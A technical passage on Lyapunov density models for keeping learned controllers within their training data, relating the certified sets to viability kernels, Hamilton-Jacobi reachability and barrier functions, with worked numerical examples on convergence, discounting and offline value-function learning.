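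Such cases cannot arise if D_c is compact and the dynamics are continuous. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a compact set is one that is bounded and contains its boundary. Suppose the agent starts from a state-action pair from which it can stay in D_c for any finite number of steps. Then for each k, some action at the next state lets it stay for k more steps. These actions all lie in a compact set, so infinitely many of them cluster around some action a*. The pairs from which the agent can last k steps form a closed set, and each of these sets contains the next as k grows, so the next state paired with a* belongs to all of them. By choosing a*, the agent is again at a pair from which it can last any finite number of steps. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent can stay in D_c forever. In the pencil example, the suitable tilts cluster around 0, which is missing from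 the data. If the data covered 0, the agent could balance the pencil there.

With a probability mass function, as in the two-branch example, D_c is finite. Every pair in it has probability at least c and all probabilities sum to 1, so D_c holds at most 1/c pairs, even if there are infinitely many states and actions. Each sweep either removes at least one pair from the set of pairs with G_k ≤ −log c or leaves that set unchanged, so at most 1/c sweeps can remove pairs. Once a sweep removes nothing, every remaining pair has a successor among the remaining pairs, so the agent can stay in the set forever and it is the exact certified set. At c = 1/8 this takes three sweeps, while the bound is eight.

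Bertsekas's 1972 paper makes the same observation about finite sets, and notes that any solution on a digital computer involves them. *On Convergence of Value Iteration* (2014) uses a related argument to prove convergence for summed costs when there are finitely many actions. Because there are finitely many, some action must attain the minimum in infinitely many sweeps.

For continuous states and actions, the gap in the proof can usually be repaired. If P is continuous and falls to zero far from the data, D_c is closed and bounded for every c > 0, and the proof then holds if the dynamics are continuous. But the dynamics may be discontinuous when a robot's foot strikes the ground, so designers can't assume continuity.

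The calculation can converge in the limit without ever finishing. Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, study systems in which the controller switches between finitely many modes. Each round of their basic iteration keeps the states from which some mode leads back into the current set. After j rounds, the remaining states are those from which the controller can stay in the region for j steps. For a compact region, they prove that these sets shrink to the largest controlled invariant set. The LDM backup performs the same calculation for all thresholds at once instead of for one region. Li and Liu also note that the iteration may not end after finitely many rounds, even for linear systems.

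For example, suppose a number x doubles at every step, with no control, and the dense region is |x| ≤ 1. The points that stay inside for k steps are those with |x| ≤ 1/2ᵏ, and only x = 0 stays forever. After ten sweeps the set still extends to 1/1024 on either side of 0, though every point in it except 0 will eventually leave the dense region.

If the designer stops early, the resulting set may be too large, because G_k is at most G and its sublevel sets therefore contain the certified set and possibly other pairs. In the two-branch example, the agent may still go right at the start state after two sweeps. A set that errs on the safe side must approximate the certified set from inside. Li and Liu compute such sets in finitely many rounds, provided the system can stay in the region even under small disturbances.

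### How the recorded behaviour changes the certified set

Kang and colleagues computed maximal LDMs for a linear system with two state variables and one action:

dx₁/dt = βx₁ + ωx₂,
dx₂/dt = −ωx₁ + βx₂ + a,

where β and ω are positive. Without control, the state spirals outwards from the origin. They converted the equations to discrete time steps and laid a grid over states from −10 to 10 and actions from −5 to 5. The grid had 201 × 201 × 101 points, or about 4.1 million, and value iteration converged in about a minute on a standard laptop.

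In one data set, the states covered the whole region evenly and the actions were random, with a normal distribution around zero. The dense state-action pairs therefore had weak actions, which cannot counteract the spiral except near the origin. At a high density threshold, the certified set was very small. In another data set, the actions were normally distributed around those of a stabilising controller, and the certified set kept most of the dense region's volume.

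Kang and colleagues used the LDM to show that, for a ring-shaped distribution and a suitable density level, the agent could circle inside the ring indefinitely. They then ran the policy that always takes the action with the lowest G. The agent stayed in the ring when it started in the certified set, but left D_c when it started in D_c outside that set. Because the LDM is maximal, no other policy could have kept it in D_c from there.

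A one-dimensional version makes the difference between random and stabilising data easy to calculate. Let x' = 1.1x + a, and let the recorded states be spread evenly from −10 to 10, with none outside. Suppose the recorded actions are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 0.1. Then

E(x, a) = E₀ + 50a²,

where E₀ is the lowest value of E. Set the threshold so that it allows actions up to one standard deviation from the mean, which means |a| ≤ 0.1 and E ≤ E₀ + 0.5.

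To hold the state at x, the agent must take the action a = −0.1x, which the threshold allows only if |x| ≤ 1. From x = 2, even the strongest allowed action lets the state grow to 2.1, 2.21, 2.331 and eventually past 10. The agent can therefore stay in dense data from only one tenth of the recorded states, although doing nothing passes the density check at all of them.

Now suppose the recorded actions are centred on −0.5x, with the same spread. The typical action shrinks the state to 0.6x, and an allowed action can differ from it by at most 0.1. From any recorded state, every allowed action leads to a state between −6.1 and 6.1, where the agent again has allowed actions, so all recorded states are in the certified set.

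With the random data, the designer could certify more states by lowering the threshold, but certifying states up to 5 instead of 1 would require allowing actions five standard deviations from the mean. The density there is about 160,000 times lower than at one standard deviation. Recordings that cover many states are therefore of little use to the LDM unless they also contain the actions needed to remain in those states.

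Grids work only for small systems: at ten points per dimension, the hopping robot would already need 10¹⁵.

### Density models and Lyapunov functions as special cases

In a static system, where f(s, a) = s, the agent can repeat its action forever at the same density. E then meets both conditions, so it is an LDM, and it is the maximal one because no LDM can be smaller than E.

Even if the system is not static, E is an LDM whenever every pair has a successor that is at least as dense. The one-dimensional system with stabilising data nearly meets this condition. G and E agree at every pair whose next state lies between −10 and 10, because the agent can always continue with the most common action there. A per-step density check would have been enough for the threshold used above. The LDM makes a difference when the recorded behaviour leads away from its own dense regions or stops before its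 consequences appear, as the games on the right branch did.

An LDM can also yield a control Lyapunov function. Let s_e be a resting point, meaning a state that some action a_e leaves unchanged. Kang and colleagues show that if G has its only minimum at (s_e, a_e) and grows without limit far from it, then

W(s) = min over a of G(s, a) − G(s_e, a_e)

is a control Lyapunov function for s_e. It is zero at s_e and positive everywhere else, because the minimum is unique. To check that W need not rise, let a be the action with the lowest G in state s. By the continuation condition, the next state has an action at which G is no larger, so W(f(s, a)) ≤ W(s).

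The random data from the one-dimensional system provides an example. Holding the state at x takes an action of size 0.1|x|, where E is E₀ + x²/2. Any plan that uses only weaker actions lets the state run off the data, so the lowest G at x is exactly E₀ + x²/2. Subtracting the value at the origin leaves

W(x) = x²/2

within the recorded range, which is a textbook Lyapunov function. The density itself has no peak at the origin, since E(x, 0) is the same for every recorded x. The bowl shape comes from the dynamics, which demand rarer actions the further the state is from 0.

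This W guarantees only that the agent can stay as close to the origin as it started. The action a = −0.1x leaves the state and W unchanged, so an agent that only keeps W from rising may never return to 0.

The stabilising data gives a larger certified set but no control Lyapunov function. At every recorded state the lowest value of G is E₀, so G has no unique minimum and W is zero throughout the range. Kang and colleagues have in mind data concentrated at a resting point, as it would be if the controller had run long enough that most recordings came from near the origin. In the two-branch example, the only resting point with dense data is −3, but G is 2.08 at all four pairs on the left, so W is also zero at 0, −1 and −2.

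## How these sets relate to viability kernels, reachability and barrier functions

Long before anyone used a data density as the constraint, control theorists were computing sets in which a system can remain forever. Viability kernels, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions are similar enough to the Lyapunov density model (LDM) that many results about them also apply to it, including results about computational errors.

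### Viability kernels and the deletion algorithm

According to *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995), Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the viability kernel in 1985. Its first applications were in economics and biology. Let K be a set of acceptable states in a system where more than one state can follow the current one, for example because a controller can choose among several actions. The viability kernel of K is the largest closed subset of K from which the system can stay in K forever. From any other state in K, the system leaves K in finite time whatever the controller does.

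Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, build on a simple way to find the kernel. It starts with K₀ = K and repeats the step

K_{n+1} = {x in K_n : F(x) contains at least one point of K_n}.

Each round deletes the states that have no surviving successor. This may leave other states without a surviving successor, so the next round deletes those. As with the LDM sweeps, the rounds end at the exact kernel if K is finite. If K is infinite, the sets K_n shrink to the kernel provided that K is compact and any limit of possible transitions is itself a possible transition.

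*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A spaceship is at one of four heights, numbered 1 to 4 from the top, and 5 means it has crashed. It can fall freely or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths, and gravity is stronger near the ground. At height 4 every action ends in a crash, so the first round deletes 4. From each of the other heights, some action keeps the ship at heights 1 to 3, so the second round deletes nothing and the kernel is {1, 2, 3}. The ship can't climb back up from height 3, but it can hover there forever.

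For continuous states, the algorithm needs a grid, and the successor of a grid point usually falls between grid points. Suppose a number x halves at every step and K is the range from −1 to 1. Every point in K is viable. But on a grid with spacing 0.1, the point 0.1 moves to 0.05, which is not on the grid, so the algorithm deletes 0.1. It then deletes 0.2, which moves to 0.1, and eventually every point except 0.

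Patrick Saint-Pierre's remedy, in *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994), is to enlarge F(x) to include all grid points within a small distance r of a true successor. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre extend his results to a wider class of systems. They prove that the computed sets converge to the true kernel as the grid spacing and the time step shrink together at suitable rates.

At any fixed spacing, the enlargement can keep states that are not viable. In the earlier example where x doubles at every step, only 0 is viable. With spacing 0.1 and r = 0.1, the enlargement gives 0.1 the successors 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the algorithm treats 0.1 as a point where the system can stay and returns {−0.1, 0, 0.1}.

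Descriptions of this error differ. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes the computed set as an outer approximation, which generally includes some points that are not viable. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes it as an inner approximation, under technical assumptions. The descriptions differ partly because they can refer to different kernels. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre show that the grid set lies inside the kernel of the enlarged system, which can be larger than the true kernel. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that for discrete-time systems the grid set may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the true kernel, and may include unsafe states. The same caution applies to an LDM computed on a grid.

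### The certified set as a viability kernel

To apply this to densities, we treat each state-action pair (s, a) as a single point whose successors are the pairs (f(s, a), a') for every possible action a'. With K = D_c, each round deletes the dense pairs whose next state has no action that forms a surviving pair. This is the LDM backup at a single threshold. If the minimum over next actions is always attained, a pair survives n rounds exactly when G_n(s, a) ≤ −log c, where G_n is the function after n sweeps of value iteration. Kang and colleagues prove that the certified set is the largest control-invariant subset of D_c, so it is the viability kernel of D_c in state-action space.

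Viability theorists more often work with sets of states. In *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), the acceptable set restricts states and controls together, as D_c does, but the kernel contains only states. For D_c, this kernel consists of the states that appear in at least one certified pair.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes sets of pairs and states together. Its algorithm deletes pairs that lead outside the current set of states, then deletes states that have no pairs left, and repeats. In the two-branch example at c = 1/8, it removes the right branch from its far end, as the LDM sweeps do, but keeps state 0 because of the pair (0, −1). The final set of states is {0, −1, −2, −3}, so the agent can stay in dense data from 0. Only the set of pairs shows that it must go left to do so.

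Aubin and Frankowska also showed that a viability kernel can describe a value function. For the problem of minimizing a discounted sum of costs, they extended the state with a budget that the running cost uses up. The viability kernel of the extended system contains every combination of state and budget for which the budget is large enough, so its lower boundary gives the optimal cost from each state.

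The same construction works for the LDM with a constant budget y. Let K contain all triples (s, a, y) with E(s, a) ≤ y. Starting from (s, a, y), the agent can stay in K forever exactly when G(s, a) ≤ y, so the viability kernel of K is the region on and above the graph of G. The slice of this kernel at y = −log c is the certified set for threshold c.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability starts from a margin ℓ, a number that is positive where the constraint holds and negative where the system has failed. A common choice is the signed distance to the nearest failure state. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, describe the resulting value as the smallest margin on the path, for the controller that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. In discrete time, with a margin that depends on states and actions, the value is

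V(s₀, a₀) = max over a₁, a₂, … of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t, a_t).

Now let the margin be the log density, ℓ = log P = −E. Since the minimum of −E is minus the maximum of E, and the maximum of a negated quantity is minus its minimum,

V(s₀, a₀) = max over a₁, a₂, … of min over t ≥ 0 of −E(s_t, a_t)
= −min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of E(s_t, a_t)
= −G(s₀, a₀).

The maximal LDM is therefore an HJ value function with its sign reversed, so the condition G ≤ −log c becomes V ≥ log c.

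The computations match as well. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses the result that an HJ computation converges to a value function whose non-negative region is the viability kernel if the initial function marks at least every viable state as safe. The LDM iteration meets this condition when it starts from G₀ = E, because all of D_c counts as safe at first. Neither computation has a guarantee if it stops before it converges.

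HJ reachability usually also allows for disturbances. An imaginary opponent chooses them to make the margin as small as possible, so the value is the margin the controller can guarantee in the worst case. Kang and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics without disturbances, so the LDM corresponds only to HJ reachability without an opponent.

A small disturbance can shrink the certified set considerably. In the one-dimensional system with random data, x' = 1.1x + a with dense actions |a| ≤ 0.1, the agent could remain in dense data from any state with |x| ≤ 1. If the opponent can add up to 0.05 to the state in either direction at every step, it can cancel half of the strongest dense action. The agent can then guarantee staying in dense data only from states with |x| ≤ 0.5, where 0.1|x| ≤ 0.05.

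### One value function for every threshold

HJ reachability normally treats states with a non-negative value as safe. To use this convention with a density threshold c, subtract log c from the margin, which gives ℓ_c = log P − log c. Subtracting a constant k from every margin on a path lowers the smallest one by k. As this happens for every sequence of actions, the best achievable value also falls by k, so

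V_c(s, a) = V(s, a) − log c.

In the two-branch example, V is −2.08 for going left from the start and −6.68 for going right. At c = 1/8 the shifted values are 0 and −4.61, so only left is safe. At c = 1/800 they are 4.61 and 0, so both are safe.

This property holds for any margin. If ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and V = 3 at some state, an agent starting there can stay at least 3 metres from every obstacle forever. The same function also gives the states from which the agent can stay at least 1 or 2 metres away. Like other undiscounted HJ value functions, the LDM therefore has the advantage of giving nested sets for all thresholds. Kang and colleagues also distinguish the LDM from earlier work because its constraint comes from the training data instead of a designer's description of physical limits, and because the designer can learn the function from the same data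 without knowing the true dynamics.

Discounting removes the shift property, so the result depends on whether the designer applies the limit before or after calculating the value function. Suppose the value function multiplies E by γᵗ at step t, with γ = 0.5. To the right of the start, E takes the values 2.08, 2.08, 2.08 and 6.68, which become 2.08, 1.04, 0.52 and 0.84 after discounting. The largest is 2.08, so going right stays within the limit for c = 1/8. If the designer subtracts the limit first, the values are 0, 0, 0 and 4.61. Discounting reduces the last one to 0.58, which is still above 0, so going right fails.

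### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) certifies one chosen set and limits how fast the system may approach its boundary. Narayanan, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Critical Model Predictive Control Using Discrete-Time Control Density Functions*, give the discrete-time version. The safe set contains all states with h(s) ≥ 0, and h is a CBF if, with a fixed number κ between 0 and 1, every state in the set has an action a such that

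h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s).

With κ = 0.2, h may fall from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64, but it can't become negative. Suppose h is a vehicle's distance to a wall in metres, and the vehicle can stop within one step. If κ = 0.1, the vehicle may move at most 1 metre closer in the next step when it is 10 metres away, and at most 10 centimetres closer when it is 1 metre away. Narayanan and colleagues note that a plain distance constraint in a short-horizon planner has no effect until the obstacle is within the planning horizon, whereas a CBF constraint can slow the approach earlier.

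A CBF can describe a safe set smaller than the largest possible one. Massiani and colleagues say that designers typically specify a conservative subset of the viability kernel in advance. Finding a suitable subset is difficult because the system may be unable to stay in a given subset even if every state in it is viable.

The other level sets of h need not be control-invariant either. The CBF condition allows h to fall from 1 to 0.8, for example, which takes the system out of the set where h ≥ 0.9. If every state had an action that met the condition with κ = 0, the agent could always keep h from falling, and every level set of h would be control-invariant. The LDM's continuation condition is this stricter requirement, applied to −G.

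The maximal LDM therefore yields a barrier function for each threshold. Define

h_c(s) = −log c − min over a of G(s, a).

In any state where h_c ≥ 0, the action with the lowest G leads to a state where h_c is no smaller, so the CBF condition holds for any κ (some definitions also require h_c to be continuous or differentiable). But h_c depends only on states, so it doesn't show whether an action is familiar. In the two-branch example at c = 1/8, h_c is 0 at both −3 and −2. The CBF condition therefore permits the step from −3 back to −2, which no player ever took, so the controller still has to check G(s, a).

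| Object | Input | Output | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability kernel | Dynamics and an acceptable set K | The largest subset of K in which the system can remain | None in the basic form |
| HJ value function | Dynamics and a margin ℓ | The best guaranteed margin from each state, and a safe set for each level | Worst case, chosen by an opponent |
| CBF | Dynamics and one candidate safe set | A function h that limits how fast the system approaches the boundary | None in the definition above |
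| Maximal LDM | Dynamics and a density P | The highest density the agent can maintain after each pair, and a certified set for each c | None |

### Counting the actions that remain

A state is either in a viability kernel or outside it. Heim and colleagues also measure how much choice the controller still has in each state. Their safety measure Λ(s) is the number of actions in state s that lead to a viable state, or the length or volume of the set of those actions if actions are continuous. For the spaceship, Λ(3) = 1, since only one of the three actions at height 3 avoids an eventual crash.

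Heim and colleagues learn the measure Λ without a model of the dynamics. After each action, the learner records 0 if the system failed, and otherwise its current estimate of Λ at the new state. Zeros spread backwards from failures one step at a time, much as the deletion algorithm works backwards from states without successors. With finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and unlimited random sampling, they prove that the estimates for all unviable state-action pairs reach 0. Learning the correct values for viable pairs also requires initial estimates that are too high, which encourage the learner to try actions that fail.

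In their experiments, Heim and colleagues replaced the table of estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for every pair along with its uncertainty. This gives up the convergence guarantee but lets the learner choose actions that are probably safe. On a continuous version of the spaceship, the estimate was close to the truth after 250 samples, 8% of which ended in failure. On a simulated running leg, it converged to a slightly conservative set after 500 samples, again with 8% failing. Both problems had only one state variable and one action variable, so the results could be checked by brute force. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for systems where failures are undesirable but not critical.

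They also claim that an agent can stay above any chosen level of Λ indefinitely, but this does not follow from their definition. Suppose state A has two actions that both lead to state B, and B has one action that stays at B and another that fails. Then Λ(A) = 2 and Λ(B) = 1, so an agent at A must drop to the lower level on its next step. The agent can always remain in the set where Λ > 0, which is the viability kernel, but the sets at higher levels need not be control-invariant, unlike an LDM's level sets.

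### Recovering the kernel with a failure penalty

Reinforcement learning engineers often discourage failure by subtracting a large penalty p from the reward. Massiani and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a fixed upper limit T_f on the time that any unviable state can take to fail. They prove that there is then a finite penalty p* above which every optimal controller stays in the viability kernel and earns as much reward as any safe controller can.

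In discrete time, with rewards between 0 and 1, their formula shows that it is enough to exceed

p* = [(1 − γ^(T_f + 1)) / (1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γ^(T_f).

The bracketed term covers the most reward the agent could gain by leaving the kernel, and dividing by γ^(T_f) offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives T_f steps later. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 13 for T_f = 10 and about 177 for T_f = 100, but with γ = 0.9 and T_f = 100 it gives about 420,000. An agent that discounts heavily therefore needs a very large penalty if failure develops slowly, and Massiani and colleagues warn that penalties this large can cause numerical problems when a network learns the value function.

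A large enough penalty also creates a gap between the values of viable and unviable states, so the designer can recover the kernel by keeping all states whose value exceeds a threshold in that gap. This requires the limit on T_f. The limit always holds with finitely many states, because an unviable path can never visit the same state twice. It fails for the number that doubles at every step, because a starting point close to 0 can take arbitrarily long to leave the range from −1 to 1. The discounted penalty therefore shrinks to zero as the starting point approaches 0, and no gap separates the value at 0 from the values at nearby points. Massiani and colleagues note that smooth continuous-time models break the assumption in the same way, but argue that real machines usually fail within a bounded time.

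To use this method for staying in-distribution, a designer would count leaving D_c as failure. The resulting value function combines the task and the constraint, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can learn it. But it certifies only one threshold and depends on the reward, so changing c or the task requires learning a new value function, while the LDM doesn't have to be relearned in either case.

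The theorem applies only if the designer tolerates no risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within a small risk limit takes a dangerous action with probability 0.1. No penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. If the penalty is below 10, the best policy always takes the dangerous action, and if it is above 10, the best policy never does. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same return.

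*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choice of actions random. The results assume finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. Because of the entropy reward, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. But a large enough penalty pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen limit, and once the penalty exceeds some finite value, the most probable action in every viable state is safe. An agent that always takes the most probable action then stays in the kernel.

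The randomness reward also favours states with more safe actions. A safe policy has an entropy of at most log Λ(s) in state s, which is 1.39 with four viable actions and 0 with only one. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures stayed further from failure and withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions, although the paper does not prove this robustness. Higher temperatures also made the hopper move more slowly, and some policies learned to stand still. If the temperature rises while the penalty stays fixed, the reward for randomness eventually outweighs the penalty and the policy becomes less safe.

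### Densities that describe where trajectories go

Control theorists also use "density function" for something unrelated to training data. Narayanan, Vaidya and colleagues trace using such functions as safety certificates to a 2004 paper by Rantzer and Prajna. In this work, the density ρ(x) describes how much time the controlled system's trajectories spend near x. Narayanan and colleagues construct ρ from a map of the obstacles and a target. This density is zero inside the obstacles and grows without limit near the target.

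In continuous time, with dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u), the controller has to choose its input u so that

∇ · (f(x, u) ρ(x)) ≥ 0

almost everywhere outside a small region around the target, and strictly above zero where trajectories start. One can picture a steady stream of new trajectories flowing through the space. The left-hand side is the rate at which they leave a small region minus the rate at which they enter it. In a steady flow, this difference equals the rate at which new trajectories start there, so it can't be negative. For example, let the target be 0 on a line and ρ(x) = 1/x². If the controller makes the system follow dx/dt = −x, the left-hand side is the derivative of −1/x, which is 1/x² and therefore positive. If the system instead runs away from the target with dx/dt = x, the result is −1/x² and the condition fails.

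The guarantee covers all starting states except possibly a set with zero volume. Narayanan and colleagues use an approximate discrete-time version of the condition in a planner for a simulated underwater vehicle, and leave the proofs of its stability and continued feasibility to other work.

The training density P also reflects where trajectories spent time, but those trajectories came from whoever collected the data. In the two-branch example, P is 1/8 on the right branch, but an agent that follows the LDM at c = 1/8 has an occupancy density of zero there. Conversely, a designer can make ρ large around a target that appears nowhere in the training data. A controller that satisfies the condition on ρ avoids the obstacles on the designer's map, but it may still enter regions where the training data is sparse.

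## Learning the value function from recorded data

Kang and colleagues train a neural network to approximate G for the hopping robot, because exact sweeps over a grid are infeasible and the robot's dynamics are unknown. They use the same recorded transitions as for their dynamics model. Their training method adapts soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a value network and a policy network together.

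### The training loop

The algorithm first fits a normalizing flow, which gives every recorded pair a score E(s, a). These scores stay fixed from then on.

Next comes a regression. For each recorded transition (s, a, s'), the algorithm computes the target

y = max{ E(s, a), γ G(s', π(s')) }

and adjusts the value network to reduce (G(s, a) − y)². Here γ is the discount factor and π is the policy network. The target is the backup from value iteration with two substitutions. The recorded next state s' replaces f(s, a), so the algorithm needs no dynamics model. The action π(s') replaces the minimum over all actions, which is too hard to compute exactly when actions are continuous.

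The algorithm trains π to output actions with low G at the recorded states, with a bonus for randomness. The targets y depend on G, so they change whenever the value network does. To slow these changes, the algorithm computes y from a copy of the network that moves 0.5% of the way towards the current version at each step. Kang and colleagues ran 3 million steps for the hopper, 500,000 for a simulated lunar lander and 200,000 for a task that controls a simulated patient's blood glucose, using 256 transitions per step.

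### Why unfamiliar actions can make G too low

The regression corrects G only at recorded pairs, but the target uses G at (s', π(s')), and the recordings may not contain that action in that state. Training pushes π towards actions with the lowest G, so π tends to select actions whose G is wrongly low. An agent that could still collect data would try such an action and learn its true value. With fixed recordings, the error remains and spreads to earlier states through the targets.

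In the two-branch example, no player moved left from state 1, so the true G(1, −1) is infinite. This pair is not in the training data, and the network might output 1.5 there. The policy then chooses −1 at state 1, and with γ = 1 the target for going right from the start becomes max{2.08, 1.5} = 2.08 instead of 6.68. As a result, going right looks as good as going left. No target can fall below the E of its recorded pair, so the error can hide only high E values at later steps. The density model might have given (1, −1) a high E, but the loss uses E only at recorded pairs.

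Kang and colleagues use two remedies. The first is to train two value networks and use the larger output in the target. If one network outputs 1.5 at (1, −1) and the other outputs 4, the target uses 4. This helps only where the networks make different errors.

The second remedy comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 method by Kumar and colleagues. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes its value function, so CQL lowers the values of actions missing from the data. An LDM needs the opposite correction, and Kang and colleagues add this term to the loss:

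−β log Σ_a exp G(s, a).

They estimate the sum from 30 sampled actions, ten drawn uniformly and twenty drawn from the policy. Reducing the term raises G at these actions, while the squared error keeps G close to its target values at the recorded state-action pairs. The weight β is 10 for the hopper and 1 for the other tasks.

The formula printed in the paper's appendix raises G most where it is already high, since the upward push on each action is proportional to exp G(s, a), leaving aside the sampling weights. Of two untried actions with G = 1.5 and G = 6.5, the one with G = 1.5 gets less than 1% of the push, although it is the one that misleads the policy. Replacing Q by −G in the original method would give β log Σ_a exp(−G(s, a)), which reverses these shares. If the code follows the printed formula, the term protects less well than intended, though raising a network's output at one action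 usually raises it at similar actions too.

Both remedies can also make G too high at harmless actions. This shrinks the certified set and leaves the agent somewhat less freedom, but it does not make a trap look safe.

### How discounting hides a distant trap

The practical algorithm starts from untrained networks instead of from E, so with γ = 1 it can converge to an unnecessarily strict solution, such as the value of 10 at the pair (−3, 0). With γ = 0.9, the backup turns 10 into 9, then 8.1, and reaches the correct 2.08 after 15 steps. A discount below 1 makes the backup a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two bounded functions to at most γ times its previous value, so every starting point leads to the same solution.

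Kang and colleagues use γ = 0.9 for the glucose task and γ = 1 for the other two. They describe the discount as a way to reduce variance or to allow for greater uncertainty about the distant future. Its effect is to multiply E at step t by γᵗ, so the discounted function is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ E(s_t, a_t).

In the two-branch example, the sparse end lies three steps from the start. At γ = 0.9, the value of going right is 0.9³ × 6.68 = 4.87 instead of 6.68. When γ is below about 0.68, γ³ × 6.68 is less than 2.08, and G is the same for right and left.

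Longer branches cause the same problem at milder discounts. If E stays at 2.08 along the branch and is 6.68 at its end, discounting hides the trap when it is at least 117 steps away at γ = 0.99, or 12 steps away at γ = 0.9. In the actual games, lengthening the branches also lowers the density along them, and at γ = 0.99 the difference already disappears with branches of 66 steps.

The discounted function is also not an LDM in the strict sense, because its backup guarantees only that some next action has G(s', a') ≤ G(s, a)/γ. G may therefore rise along the path, as it does on the right branch at γ = 0.9, from 4.87 to 5.41, 6.02 and 6.68. An agent that is within the limit now may then have no permitted action later.

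### A discount that keeps the trap visible

Researchers in reachability analysis had met this difficulty before. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, obtained a contraction by taking the minimum of discounted rewards along a path. The LDM's discount works in the same way with the sign reversed. In *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) used a different modification, which let them learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Applied to E, their backup is

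G(s, a) = (1 − γ) E(s, a) + γ max{ E(s, a), min over a' of G(s', a') }.

*$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ in this equation as the probability that an episode continues after each step. In the two-branch example, an agent that goes right reaches the sparse end with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and stops before reaching it with probability 0.271. The value of going right is 0.271 × 2.08 + 0.729 × 6.68 = 5.44. The table compares the two backups for going right from the start. Going left has a value of 2.08 in every case.

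| γ | LDM backup | Fisac and colleagues' backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| 0.99 | 6.49 | 6.55 |
| 0.9 | 4.87 | 5.44 |
| 0.8 | 3.42 | 4.44 |
| 0.6 | 2.08 | 3.07 |

For a sparse end n steps away, the second backup gives 2.08 + 4.61γⁿ, which is above 2.08 for every positive γ. With γ = 0.99 and n = 117, where the LDM backup no longer shows a difference, the second backup gives 3.50.

This backup also preserves the shift property that the LDM loses when discounted. Adding a constant k to E everywhere adds k to G, because k passes through both the average and the maximum. The designer can therefore still apply any threshold after training, and the choice of units does not affect which action has the lower G. Under the discounted LDM backup, the choice of units can affect how actions compare. Suppose the two values of E came from a continuous density, and the designer changed one length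 coordinate from metres to centimetres. This adds 4.61 to E everywhere, raising it to 6.68 along the branches and 11.29 at the sparse end. At γ = 0.8, the discounted value of the sparse end is now 5.78, which is below 6.68, so the trap that was visible in metres is hidden.

Neither backup is safe with an arbitrary threshold, because both underestimate the undiscounted G when E is positive. The LDM backup multiplies a positive future value by a number below 1. The other backup averages the undiscounted result with E(s, a), which is never larger than that result. At c = 1/400, the limit on G is 5.99 and the undiscounted LDM forbids going right. At γ = 0.9, both discounted versions allow it, with values of 4.87 and 5.44. They also allow the step from 1 to 2. At state 2, their values are 6.02 and 6.22, so both forbid the only recorded action. The agent is then stuck, like the planner that checks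 density alone.

A continuous density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, which makes E negative. Suppose an agent can stand still forever at a density of 7.4, where E = −2 and so G = −2. Starting from −2 with γ = 0.9, repeated LDM backups give −1.8, then −1.62, and approach 0. They therefore overestimate G, and for any c above 1 the certified set is empty however dense the data is. The backup of Fisac and colleagues returns −2 every time and never overestimates G, whatever the sign of E.

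If the designer chooses c in advance, subtracting the limit before discounting also keeps the trap detectable, but the violation's contribution to the value shrinks with distance. A violation of 4.61 that is 1,000 steps away contributes only 0.0002 at γ = 0.99, so a small error in the network can change its sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a backup that is a contraction and leaves the boundary of the reachable set unchanged. In its numerical experiments, this boundary closely matched that of standard HJ solutions. Even an exact boundary is difficult to learn if the values on either side are nearly equal.

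### Classifying viable states layer by layer

Learning a yes-or-no answer keeps the values from shrinking. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) uses the fact that safety is binary to train a safety value function with an operator that is not a contraction. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the deletion algorithm for viability kernels into a series of classification problems.

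MoViL starts with the set of states that have no recorded safety violation. For layer k, it labels a recorded transition 1 if the transition is free of violations and its next state belongs to the set from layer k − 1, and 0 otherwise. A network then learns to predict this label from the state alone. MoViL removes states with low predictions from the set and repeats the process for the next layer. Because the labels are always 0 or 1, they do not shrink as the danger gets farther away.

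Most recorded actions in a viable state may still lead to failure. The training loss is therefore a cross-entropy that weights positive labels by 0.995 and negative labels by 0.005. If a fraction p of the recorded actions in a state lead to the previous set, the ideal output is

0.995p / (0.995p + 0.005(1 − p)).

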